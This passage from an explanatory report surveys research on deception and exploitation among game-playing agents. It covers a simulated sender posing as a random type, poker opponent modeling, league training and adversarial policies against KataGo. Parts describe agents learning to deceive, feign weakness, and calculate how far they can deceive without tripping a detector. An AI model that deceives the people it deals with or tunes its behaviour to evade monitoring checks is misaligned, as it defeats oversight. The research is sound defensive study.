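A deeper sender can simulate all this, and it poses as a random sender. Its first offer is fairly high, so the receiver practically rules out the type that starts near zero. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer and so could make a run of low ones. Depending on how much the sender insists on keeping, it ends up with 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects it to. Alon and colleagues measured the deception directly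 by tracking the probability that the receiver assigned to each type. The receiver considered a random sender the most likely type throughout.

This receiver revises its beliefs after every offer, so it adapts in a limited sense. But it considers only a fixed set of explanations, so more evidence only strengthens its belief in the wrong one.

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that adds two checks. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each type it knows and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. If the real offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, they probably did not come from that type. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings fall within the range that type would normally produce. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.

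When no type is left, the receiver concludes that it faces something outside its model and refuses every later offer. This hurts both players, so the deeper sender, which can predict the refusal, has a reason to avoid it. In the simulations the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and make some of them more generous. With one group of settings, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent.

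Strict checks often mistake a genuinely random sender for a deceiver, which loses the receiver money it could have had. No single setting of the checks worked best against every sender, and some combinations cut the receiver's earnings by more than half against one of the deceivers. The deceiver can also calculate exactly how much it can deceive the receiver without triggering the checks. The defence therefore limits the profit from deception but doesn't reveal what the sender is doing.

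Alon and colleagues also tested a deceiver in a zero-sum game against opponents that reason at different depths. One player knows which of two payoff tables is in force, and the other has to infer it from that player's moves. The informed player at first behaves as though the other table were in force. A shallow opponent is deceived and picks the option that loses it 4 points. An opponent that reasons more deeply than the deceiver recognizes the deception and picks an option that earns it 2 points a round, which the deceiver loses. The deceiver cannot model an opponent that knows about the deception, so it attributes the losses to chance and continues. When Alon and colleagues gave the deceiver the same kind of alarm, it switched to the safest policy available, which in this game amounts to playing honestly, and both players then earned zero.

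The deeper players in these simulations plan with an accurate model of their victim, whereas a learner trained by reward starts without one and must discover what works by trial and error. Alon and colleagues note that deception learned this way usually requires a victim that does not adapt, and enough interactions to find its weaknesses without provoking it to change its behavior. Training against a fixed opponent meets both conditions.

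### When listeners learn from being deceived

All these models assume a fixed mix of listeners, but a deceived listener may not stay gullible. In the Paris experiment, each person played the 20-period game five times with changing partners. In the last two games, 30 per cent of receivers who had already been deceived by the delayed lie became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3 per cent of those who had never encountered it.

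Receivers learned more when they also knew what human senders stood to gain. In the first two of these games, the delayed lie earned 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for other tactics. From the third game on, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A few exposures to the lie were enough to remove most of its advantage, at least among receivers who knew the senders' incentives.

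In *Analysts, Incentives, and Exaggeration*, most participants in the role of forecaster were dishonest, and most traders trusted them anyway. The traders did not appear to change their behaviour even after seeing evidence of deceptive forecasts. Liars, however, may adjust to the risk of detection. In an experimental study that the economist Marie Claire Villeval co-authored, concern for reputation led people to replace lies that others could detect with lies they could deny, rather than to become honest.

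New listeners can also keep a deception profitable after the old ones have learned. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) describes the learning as collective. Newcomers receive a summary of how earlier players behaved, base their own play on it, and add to the record for the next group. If the summary gives only an overall rate of lying, it can be accurate and still leave each newcomer open to the same trick.

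An original calculation shows how much turnover a liar might need. In the earlier case, lying to everyone is worthwhile only if at least 80 per cent of listeners are gullible. Suppose that 90 per cent are gullible at first, and each lie makes 5 per cent of those who are still gullible permanently wary. After three lies, only 77 per cent are gullible, and lying to everyone is no longer worthwhile. For the speaker to go on lying indefinitely, newcomers, 90 per cent of them gullible, would have to replace about 29 per cent of the audience between lies.

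A speaker that targets its lies is even more sensitive to listeners' learning if the cues it uses to pick targets don't change when a listener becomes wary. In the example with 1,000 listeners, the speaker correctly flagged 18 gullible people. If four of them become wary but still look gullible, lying to the group gains 14 and loses 16, even if the speaker never flags anyone else by mistake.

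## Poker programs built to beat one opponent

Full-sized poker, unlike the bluffing game, is too large to solve by hand, so researchers test the same ideas by building a program to beat one opponent and then playing it against others. Nearly all of their studies measure exploitation in general, by counting chips won, and only a few report anything about bluffing.

### Counting an opponent's actions

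Johanson and colleagues worked with two-player, fixed-bet Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, far too many for them to compute a best response exactly, so they used a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has about 6.5 billion states.

Their method, the frequentist best response, has three steps. First, the target program plays up to 5 million hands of the full game against a trivial player that calls and raises equally often, which puts the target in a wide range of situations. Next, a counter records how often the target folded, called and raised in each situation of a simplified version of the game, and these frequencies are the model of the target. Finally, an algorithm computes the best response to the model, and the resulting policy plays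 the full game.

In situations the target never reached, the model predicts a call by default. The response therefore avoids bluffing there, even if the real target would fold.

Johanson and colleagues built responses to seven programs. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 had jointly won a 2006 computer poker competition. S1239, S1399 and S2298 were near-equilibrium programs made with a single method, while A60 and A80 were failed attempts at exploitative play. An eighth program, CFR5, was a newer near-equilibrium player. The table shows what each row won against each column in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

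| Response to | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −144 | −210 |
| PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 | −36 | −23 | −48 | −97 |
| A60 | −442 | −499 | 2,170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −377 | −620 |
| A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | 1,048 | −251 | −231 | −266 | −331 |
| S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | −42 | 106 | 91 | −32 | −87 |
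| S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | −77 | 75 | 118 | −46 | −109 |
| S2298 | −39 | 51 | −50 | −26 | 42 | 50 | 33 | −41 |
| None (CFR5 itself) | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 |

Every response beat its own target, but the responses lost 42 of their 49 pairings with other programs. The response to A60 won 2,170 from A60, nearly three times what a player who always folds would lose. It lost between 305 and 701 to every other program, and 701 is almost as bad as folding every hand. CFR5 won only 93 from A60 but lost to none of the seven. Although A60 was weak, it beat all six of the responses to other programs.

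The main exception involves S1239 and S1399, which differ only in how long the same algorithm ran. The response to S1399 won 75 millibets from S1239, compared with 106 for the response to S1239. But CFR5, which was not designed to exploit any particular opponent, won 70, so the response to S1399 gained only 5 of a possible 36 extra millibets. Transfer was better in the other direction, with the response to S1239 gaining 23 of a possible 50 extra millibets against S1399.

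The responses to the three S programs also beat PsOpti6, by 38 to 105, but CFR5 beat PsOpti6 by 123. Beating an unseen opponent is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless the margin exceeds what equilibrium play would have won. All eight programs were fixed, so the table does not show what would happen against opponents that adapt.

### Allowing for a wrong model

In the same paper, Johanson and colleagues propose the restricted Nash response for a developer who only partly trusts the model. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe it as two copies of one game joined by a coin flip that the opponent sees but the learner doesn't. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise it can play any strategy, and it knows that the learner hopes to exploit the model. An algorithm then finds an equilibrium of the combined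 game, and the learner's strategy in that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response.

In a zero-sum game, this is the policy that maximises:

p × (winnings against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

At p = 0 the result is an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In between, p sets how much more the policy must win from the model to justify each extra unit of exploitability. No policy with the same exploitability or less can win more from the model, because such a policy would score higher on the formula.

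In the bluffing game, constant bluffing earns 0.3 chips per hand more than equilibrium play against a model that calls 20 per cent of bets, but 0.5 less against an opponent that fully exploits it. If p is the probability that the opponent plays like the model, constant bluffing is worthwhile when 0.3 × p exceeds 0.5 × (1 − p), or when p is above 0.625. The learner therefore bluffs with half its losing hands when p is below 0.625 and with all of them when p is above it.

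The free opponent's behaviour explains the jump. At p = 0.5 it calls 80 per cent of bets, which brings the average calling rate to 50 per cent and leaves the learner nothing to exploit. As p rises, the free opponent appears less often and has to call more to keep the average at 50 per cent. At p = 0.625 it calls every bet, so at higher values of p the average falls below 50 per cent.

For any model that calls a share c of bets, where c is below one half, the threshold for p is 0.5 / (1 − c). If the model calls 49 per cent of bets, p has to exceed 0.98 before the learner changes its bluffing. An ordinary best response to the same model would always bluff.

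In this game, an intermediate bluffing rate that earns half the extra profit is also half as exploitable. But in full poker, Johanson and colleagues found that the curves of profit against exploitability were strongly concave, so giving up a little profit removed most of the exploitability.

In a game with many situations, the learner can exploit the opponent's biggest mistakes and leave the small ones alone. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that the players meet two versions of the bluffing game equally often and can tell them apart. The opponent never calls in the first version and calls 40 per cent of bets in the second. Constant bluffing in both versions earns 0.3 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, but is exploitable by 0.5 chips per hand. For any p between 0.5 and 0.83, the restricted response bluffs constantly only in the first version, which keeps 0.25 of the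 0.3 chips and halves the exploitability. A learner with a limit on its exploitability may therefore still bluff heavily where its opponent folds most.

In the poker experiment, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each target so that the response was exploitable by about 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game. The next table compares the two kinds of response. "Worst other result" is the largest loss to any program except the target.

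| Target | Best response: from target | Best response: worst other result | Restricted response: from target | Restricted response: worst other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −97 | 234 | −28 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1239 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 |

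The restricted response to A60 gave up almost three quarters of the profit, but still won six times as much from A60 as CFR5 did. Restricted responses also transferred better between the nearly identical programs S1399 and S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 millibets from S1239, only 6 less than the restricted response to S1239 did. It kept 35 of the 41 millibets available beyond CFR5's winnings, whereas the ordinary best response had kept 5 of 36.

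Johanson and colleagues then had a program switch among four responses during 1,000-hand matches, according to how well each was doing. They tested it against two programs that other developers had entered in the 2006 competition. With restricted responses, it won more from them than a near-equilibrium player did, but with ordinary best responses it did poorly. The best responses did give it a good average against the four programs they were trained to beat, but that came entirely from one of the four, A80.

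### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

A restricted response can still perform poorly if the opponent model is built from too little data. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this on a slightly over-aggressive program similar to one called Orange. In the simplified game, even a perfect counter-strategy could win only 28 millibets per game from this program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent.

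A million games of the target playing against itself were useless for building restricted responses, because the target avoided many situations that a new opponent could force on it. The model filled the gaps in the data with its default of always calling. A learner that studies only these games could miss profitable bluffs, because it has never seen how the target reacts to unfamiliar bets.

Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, replaces the single p with a separate probability for each situation. In one version, the probability is zero where there are no observations, so the learner prepares for the worst possible opponent there. It rises steadily to a chosen maximum at ten observations. These responses did not overfit, even when the maximum was 1, and they could use the self-play records. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games they gained very little, but for any maximum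 below 1 they also became only slightly more exploitable. A version that applied the maximum after a single observation still overfitted, so unreliable counts contributed to the problem along with the gaps in the data.

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm model an opponent by combining its observed action frequencies with an equilibrium strategy, which fills the gaps in the observations. Their program can exploit opponents after only a few interactions. However, it plays a best response to its current model, so it lacks the protection that a restricted response gives if the model is wrong.

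### Checking a strategy before playing it

Even a cautious model can be wrong in ways its builder did not foresee, so Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check the finished strategy directly. They tested their program against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em. Half played an equilibrium except for one or two obvious mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision.

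Li and Huang first measured what restricted responses could achieve with a perfect model of the opponent. Against one strong deviator, the response with p = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. This opponent called too often, so in theory a good response would bluff less than equilibrium play does, though Li and Huang did not count bluffs. Against a mild deviator, responses with low exploitability gained almost nothing. The best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy in this comparison, losing up to 3.01 chips per hand.

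In actual play, the program has to find the weaknesses. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each group of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the whole statistical interval around it lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Its model of the opponent then includes the smallest deviation from equilibrium within that interval.

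At set points in the match, the program computes a restricted response to this model. It then searches the entire original game for the opponent policy that would win the most against that response. If the expected loss to that policy is more than 0.15 chips per hand, the program discards the response and uses a smaller p. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's profit but cannot push its expected loss past the limit, apart from a small numerical error.

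In the last fifth of an 800-hand match, the program earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, about 18 per cent of what exact best responses would have earned. The program made a reliable profit from 13 of the 24 opponents. A cruder program used the same detector but chose at random before each hand between equilibrium play and a best response to the model. It earned slightly more, 0.227 chips, but its worst strategy was exploitable by 2.04.

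Li and Huang also ran the program against adapting opponents, which few of these studies do. One opponent computed a new best response every time the program changed its strategy. The program's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips, whereas a version without the limit lost an average of 1.79 per hand. Li and Huang scripted another opponent to feign a weakness and then attack once the program had moved to exploit it. The limit reduced the program's loss to this decoy from 1.25 chips per hand to 0.009, without detecting the deception.

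Playing safely makes subtle weaknesses harder to exploit, because confirming them takes many hands. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time rather than 10 per cent requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide at most 155 for each group of situations. In a separate test with a different detector, the program found a weakness to exploit in one of the 12 opponents with subtle weaknesses after 800 hands, and in seven after 5,000.

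The exact check is also practical only in small games. Programs for large games usually look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. Milec and colleagues point out that earlier methods assume the opponent plays rationally beyond that point, so they overlook any mistakes it would make later. Such a program could miss a bluff that works only because the opponent folds in the final betting round. Milec and colleagues' method also applies the opponent model to these later moves, and it more than doubled winnings against opponents whose mistakes came late.

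### Training an opponent to estimate exploitability

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that computing exploitability exactly normally means working through the entire game. In games too large for this, researchers have to rely on the lower bound from a retrained opponent.

*Approximate exploitability* shows how far that bound can fall below a policy's true exploitability. The method combines reinforcement learning with a search that has access to the frozen policy. In Leduc hold'em, a neural network trained this way found 86 per cent of the exploitability of a random player and 93 per cent of that of a learned policy. In a much larger version of poker, it found 99 per cent for a random player but only 69 per cent for a player that always calls. The share found also depends on the exploiter. A search that relied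 on a simple poker rule found almost all of the always-calling player's exploitability but only 65 per cent of the random player's.

A failure to find any weakness is even harder to interpret. The same method beat an early version of a chess program but not later ones. The paper suggests that the exploiter never beat the later versions by chance, so it had no wins to learn from. Those versions may still have had weaknesses.

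Ordinary matches can be even more misleading, because they can greatly understate how exploitable a policy is. In Leduc hold'em, a near-equilibrium program won only 30 per cent as much from the learned policy as a best response could have.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied the trained-opponent test to Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. In the version they used most, each player holds three hidden digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns either challenging the last bid or making a higher one. A bid, such as "four 2s", is a claim about how many times a digit appears in all the hands combined. Once everyone else has challenged a bid, the bidder can let it stand or replace it once with a higher one, called a rebid. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is true and loses one unit to each if it is false.

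Solly learned through self-play. Dewey and colleagues froze it and trained new opponents against it for a million steps each. In the three-player game, these opponents won about 1.0 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. A larger network did no better, but Dewey and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound. Low exploitability also doesn't provide the same guarantee with three players as it does in a two-player zero-sum game.

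In the two-player game, Solly lost about 12 units per 100 hands to its trained opponent, with a standard error of 3. Against elite human players it lost 4, with a standard error of 10, so 100 hands were too few to show whether the players had found a weakness.

### How much of the profit comes from bluffing

Johanson and colleagues did not break down their programs' profits by type of play. The PsOpti and S programs may have folded too often in some situations and called too often in others, so we can't tell from the winnings whether the responses bluffed more or less than an equilibrium player.

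The results of Murgoci and colleagues suggest that bluffing may account for little of the profit in some games. In Leduc hold'em, their program won the most from reckless opponents that raised or bluffed too much, and had little to gain from cautious ones. This fits the structure of the game, because a player who folds loses only the chips already in the pot, while a reckless player keeps adding chips with weak cards. A program can exploit a reckless player by calling its bluffs, which involves no deception.

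Deception may play a larger role in games where players make claims. Li and Huang also tested their program on Liar's Dice, in which players bid on hidden dice and can challenge a bid they think is false. A best response could win 0.20 or 0.40 units per game from "trusting" opponents that challenged too rarely, but only 0.03 to 0.13 from opponents that bluffed or challenged too often. The comparison is rough, because Li and Huang chose how strong to make each weakness. They did not report how many false bids their program made.

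*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* comes closest to a direct comparison of bluffing rates. It used a 52-card version of the game, and its main detector counted a raise as a bluff if the player had no pair and held a nine or lower. CFR, which seeks an equilibrium, bluffed more often than DQN, which maximises reward. By this measure, opponents folded to 36 per cent of CFR's bluffs and 34 per cent of DQN's. With a stricter statistical detector, the figures were 37 and 39 per cent. CFR also bluffed with a wider range of cards, while DQN bluffed mostly with threes to sixes.

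These results show that a reward-maximising learner doesn't necessarily bluff more than an equilibrium-seeking one. But the two programs trained against each other rather than against a fixed opponent, and CFR had not reached an equilibrium after 100,000 games. The main detector also defines bluffing loosely. A nine beats seven of the other twelve ranks, so some of the raises it counted as bluffs may have been honest bets on a decent hand.

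Dewey and colleagues report that Solly rebid in about 33 per cent of hands in three-player games, compared with about 8 per cent for each human player. They interpret this as Solly using the rebid to bluff more often. But a player with a strong hand may also rebid, raising a modest first bid that was made to test the others. The rate is therefore an upper limit on how often Solly bluffed by rebidding, and it does not count any bluffs in ordinary bids.

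Solly also played language models that generally assumed nobody was bluffing. It won 60 per cent of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55 per cent against o3, both OpenAI models. Most of these wins came when the language model challenged a true bid. False bids would have been a promising strategy against such trusting opponents, but Solly was not trained against these models, and there is little sign in its record that it profited mainly from lies they believed.

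## Deep reinforcement learning agents trained in pairs and in populations

Poker researchers can count how often an opponent folds or calls and compute a reply. Games with large maps or simulated bodies have too many situations for that, so researchers use deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. The training partner is often another learner rather than a fixed opponent, but the finished policy can still fit that partner too closely. The studies below measure exploitation in general by counting points or wins. None set out to measure deception, but two contain relevant evidence.

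### Pairing agents from separate runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this overfitting by swapping partners. Two agents learn together, each treating the other as part of its environment. The researchers repeat the whole experiment several times and change only the seed of the random number generator. They then pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, and record the total reward of the two players, averaged over 100 episodes. The results form a square table called the joint policy correlation matrix. Pairs that learned together are on its diagonal, and pairs of strangers fill the other cells. If D is the average on the diagonal and O is the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is:

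(D − O) / D

In laser tag, each agent sees only part of a grid and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On a small map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them, while agents that had not trained together scored 20.03, or 34.2 per cent less. On two larger maps, where the agents saw less of the game, the differences were 62.5 and 71.7 per cent.

Two other games showed almost no loss, one in which the agents collect apples (0.3 per cent) and one in which both earn a point once each has reached its own destination (2.2 per cent). This is presumably because neither game requires coordination. An agent that has learned the way to its destination can walk there whoever its partner is.

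The measure adds both players' points, so it does not show who won at laser tag. Two agents that had not trained together and seldom found each other would also produce a low total. The loss shows that the policies depended on a particular partner, but not that either agent had learned to exploit that partner's weaknesses.

### Training against a growing population

The remedy that Lanctot and colleagues propose is called policy-space response oracles. It works as follows:

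1. Give each player a set of policies, which at first contains only one that acts at random.
2. Play every combination of policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy is the only move, and solve it for a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. These opponents stay frozen, so ordinary single-agent methods apply.
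5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing payoffs and return to step 3.

The training method depends on the solver in step 3. If the solver puts all the weight on the latest policy, the players produce a chain of best responses, which can cycle. If it weights all policies equally, the result is fictitious play. If it uses an equilibrium of the table, the result is an older method called double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy a minimum probability, because a learner that meets only equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

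The bluffing game is a small example (original calculation). Suppose the bettor starts with a policy of never bluffing, and the opponent starts by folding to every bet. The bettor adds the best response to folding, which is constant bluffing, and the opponent then adds the best response to constant bluffing, which is calling every bet. Never bluffing earns the bettor 1 chip against folding and 2 against calling, while constant bluffing earns 2 against folding and 1 against calling. In the solution of this two-by-two game, each player chooses between its two policies with equal probability. The bettor then bluffs with half its losing hands and the opponent calls half the bets. These are the equilibrium rates, so neither player can find a better response. The mixture protects each player, since each of the four policies is exploitable by 0.5 when played alone.

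In laser tag, a parallel version with ten levels of policies cut the loss between agents that had not trained together to between 5.5 and 15 per cent. On the hardest map, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 per cent with five and 15.0 per cent with ten. Playing only the last policy instead of the mixture raised the loss on two maps, in one case from 8.2 to 27 per cent, but slightly lowered it on the third.

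Lanctot and colleagues also compared population methods with a neural-network version of fictitious play on Leduc hold'em. Fictitious play was less exploitable, but the population methods won more from fixed opponents. Restricted Nash responses involve the same trade-off in poker.

### Opponents whose job is to find weaknesses

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies largely out of each other's sight. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the trouble with self-play in this game is that an agent can forget how to beat its own earlier versions. Its strategies may then cycle, as in the bluffing game. Even practice against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong agents.

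*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the solution, a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents try to beat all opponents. They play about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen past players, with more games against those that beat them most often. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their flaws. League exploiters look for strategies that no past player can beat. Exploiters need not be good general players. The main exploiters regularly return to a policy that imitates human games, so that they search for new flaws instead of refining an old one.

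In a simplified version of the experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, and raised a score for how well the whole league resists exploitation from 6 to 62 per cent. An ordinary rating can mislead. Agents trained by self-play alone reached 1,519, almost the same as agents that also practised against past players, but their worst win rate against their own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for agents trained with the mix.

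The finished agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the game's official server. They played under anonymous accounts, so their opponents could not study them, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches do not directly measure how exploitable the agents would be in repeated play. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters explicit goals, which made them much better at finding flaws.

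### Variety and number

A larger population helps only if the new members behave differently. In the bluffing game, an agent learns to bluff every time whether it trains against one opponent that calls 20 per cent of bets or a thousand of them. Adding a single opponent that calls every bet gives the agent new experience, because bluffing loses against that opponent. AlphaStar used exploiter agents to provide such opponents.

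Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the effect of population size. They trained an agent against several opponents that differed only in their random starting point, froze it, and measured how much training a new attacker needed to beat it. In laser tag, protection increased as the population grew from 20 to 80 opponents, but with diminishing returns. An attacker needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. In Simple Push, a simpler game, two opponents gave as much protection as 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, which two opponents may cover, while laser tag allows more variation.

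This explanation fits both results, but no experiment here held the number of opponents constant and changed only their variety. The StarCraft comparison added agents whenever it added exploiters. Training with 80 opponents also took about 81 times as much practice in total, and the protection was incomplete, since laser tag attackers that trained for long enough still did better than their opponents on average.

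### Scoring exploitation and resistance separately

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built a test that measures how well a player exploits others and resists being exploited. A match lasts 1,000 throws, with a point for each win and minus one for each loss. The opponents are 43 scripted programs, mostly from tournaments held in the early 2000s. Some are trivial, such as one that always plays rock, while others adapt during the match. Iocaine Powder, which won the first tournament, keeps several predictions of its opponent's next throw and follows whichever strategy would have done best so far. A learner that practises against these programs therefore meets opponents that react to it, even though their code never changes.

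The first score is a player's average winnings per match against a randomly chosen program. The second is its average loss per match to the program that beats it by the most.

| Player | Average winnings | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (script) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (learned) | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder (script) | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott (script) | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201 | 46 |
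| Random play | 0 | 9 |
| Q-learning against another Q-learner | −1 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Random play is the equilibrium of this game, so its worst loss should be zero. The measured value of 9 comes from taking the largest of many noisy averages. Phasenbott and Iocaine Powder have similar winnings, but one program beats Phasenbott by 112 points a match.

One learner reached 220 points a match when it trained and played against the whole population of 43 programs. When Lanctot and colleagues trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, over 50 different splits, it scored 120 to 130 points a match. More than half of its skill at exploitation therefore transferred to unseen programs. Also training it to identify which program it was facing improved its results by about 11 to 16 points.

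PopRL trains this learner alongside a second copy that is also learning. The learner plays some matches against the scripts and the rest against the copy, which learns to exploit any weakness the learner develops in beating the scripts. The idea comes partly from the restricted Nash response. PopRL's worst loss was 11, but this is limited evidence that it is hard to exploit, because it had trained against every script used in the test. Testing against these scripts also tends to underestimate exploitability. When the researchers trained learners to beat each script, the scripts' average worst loss rose from 316 to 420.

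### Attackers trained against a frozen victim

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents (attackers) against finished agents (victims) in simulated sports between humanoid robots. The experiment shows how a victim fares against an opponent that has adapted to it. Because the victim stayed fixed while the attacker trained, the attacker's later results also show how well a strategy learned against a frozen model transfers.

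In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games against a runner that had learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of time steps. The attacking blocker, after less than 3 per cent as much training, won 86 per cent. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

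Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant value. The blinded runner beat the attacking blocker in 99 per cent of games, although it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker. The attack therefore depended on what the runner observed. A motionless blocker won less than 1 per cent of games, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner. The attacks were much weaker in a sumo game between four-legged robots, which had fewer joints and so gave the victim fewer positions to observe.

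These victims played worse than people would, so poor skill might explain their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their attacker could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network but not see its weights. The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead, but a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely.

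Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place and found a different attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It beat the original KataGo in 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting, and in 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million, although the attacker loses to human amateurs.

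The attacker's learned policy transferred poorly to other strong Go programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick himself. He beat Leela Zero, and he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people have since beaten several more programs the same way. The programs shared the weakness, but the attacker had learned a version of the trick too closely fitted to KataGo. An attacker can therefore have a low win rate against an unseen opponent even when that opponent has a weakness that a more flexible player could exploit.

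### Whether retraining removes the weakness

The victims can also learn from the attack. The attacker had won most games against a frozen runner, but its win rate fell to about 10 per cent after Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against it. They then froze the improved runner and trained a new attacker, which won at least as often as the first had originally. It used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

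KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its self-play in December 2022, at first in 0.08 per cent of games. Within months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47 per cent of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

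In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, to see whether the network's design had caused the weakness. The table gives the attackers' win rates and, where it matters, the number of positions the Go program searched per move.

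| Defence | Earlier attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robot runner trained against its attacker | About 10% | At least as high as the first attack |
| KataGo trained on ring positions | 0% | 56% (65,536 positions) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single figures | 42% (65,536 positions) |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512 positions) | 78% (65,536 positions) |

Retraining mostly replaced one weakness with another, often a similar one. Most of the successful new attacks on Go programs still captured a ring, with a different size or arrangement of stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor. In the one new kind of attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from capturing one back, which saved a group of the attacker's stones that had been as good as lost. This attack won 91 per cent of games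 when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when it searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round program won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

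A similar pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker found another weak point.

In all these experiments, the victim stayed frozen while the attacker trained. An old exploit usually failed after the victim had retrained, but the attacker usually found another by training further against the new frozen victim. The experiments do not show whether an attacker could keep winning against a victim that learned continuously. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during play but did not test any.

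### Confusion, false beliefs and feints

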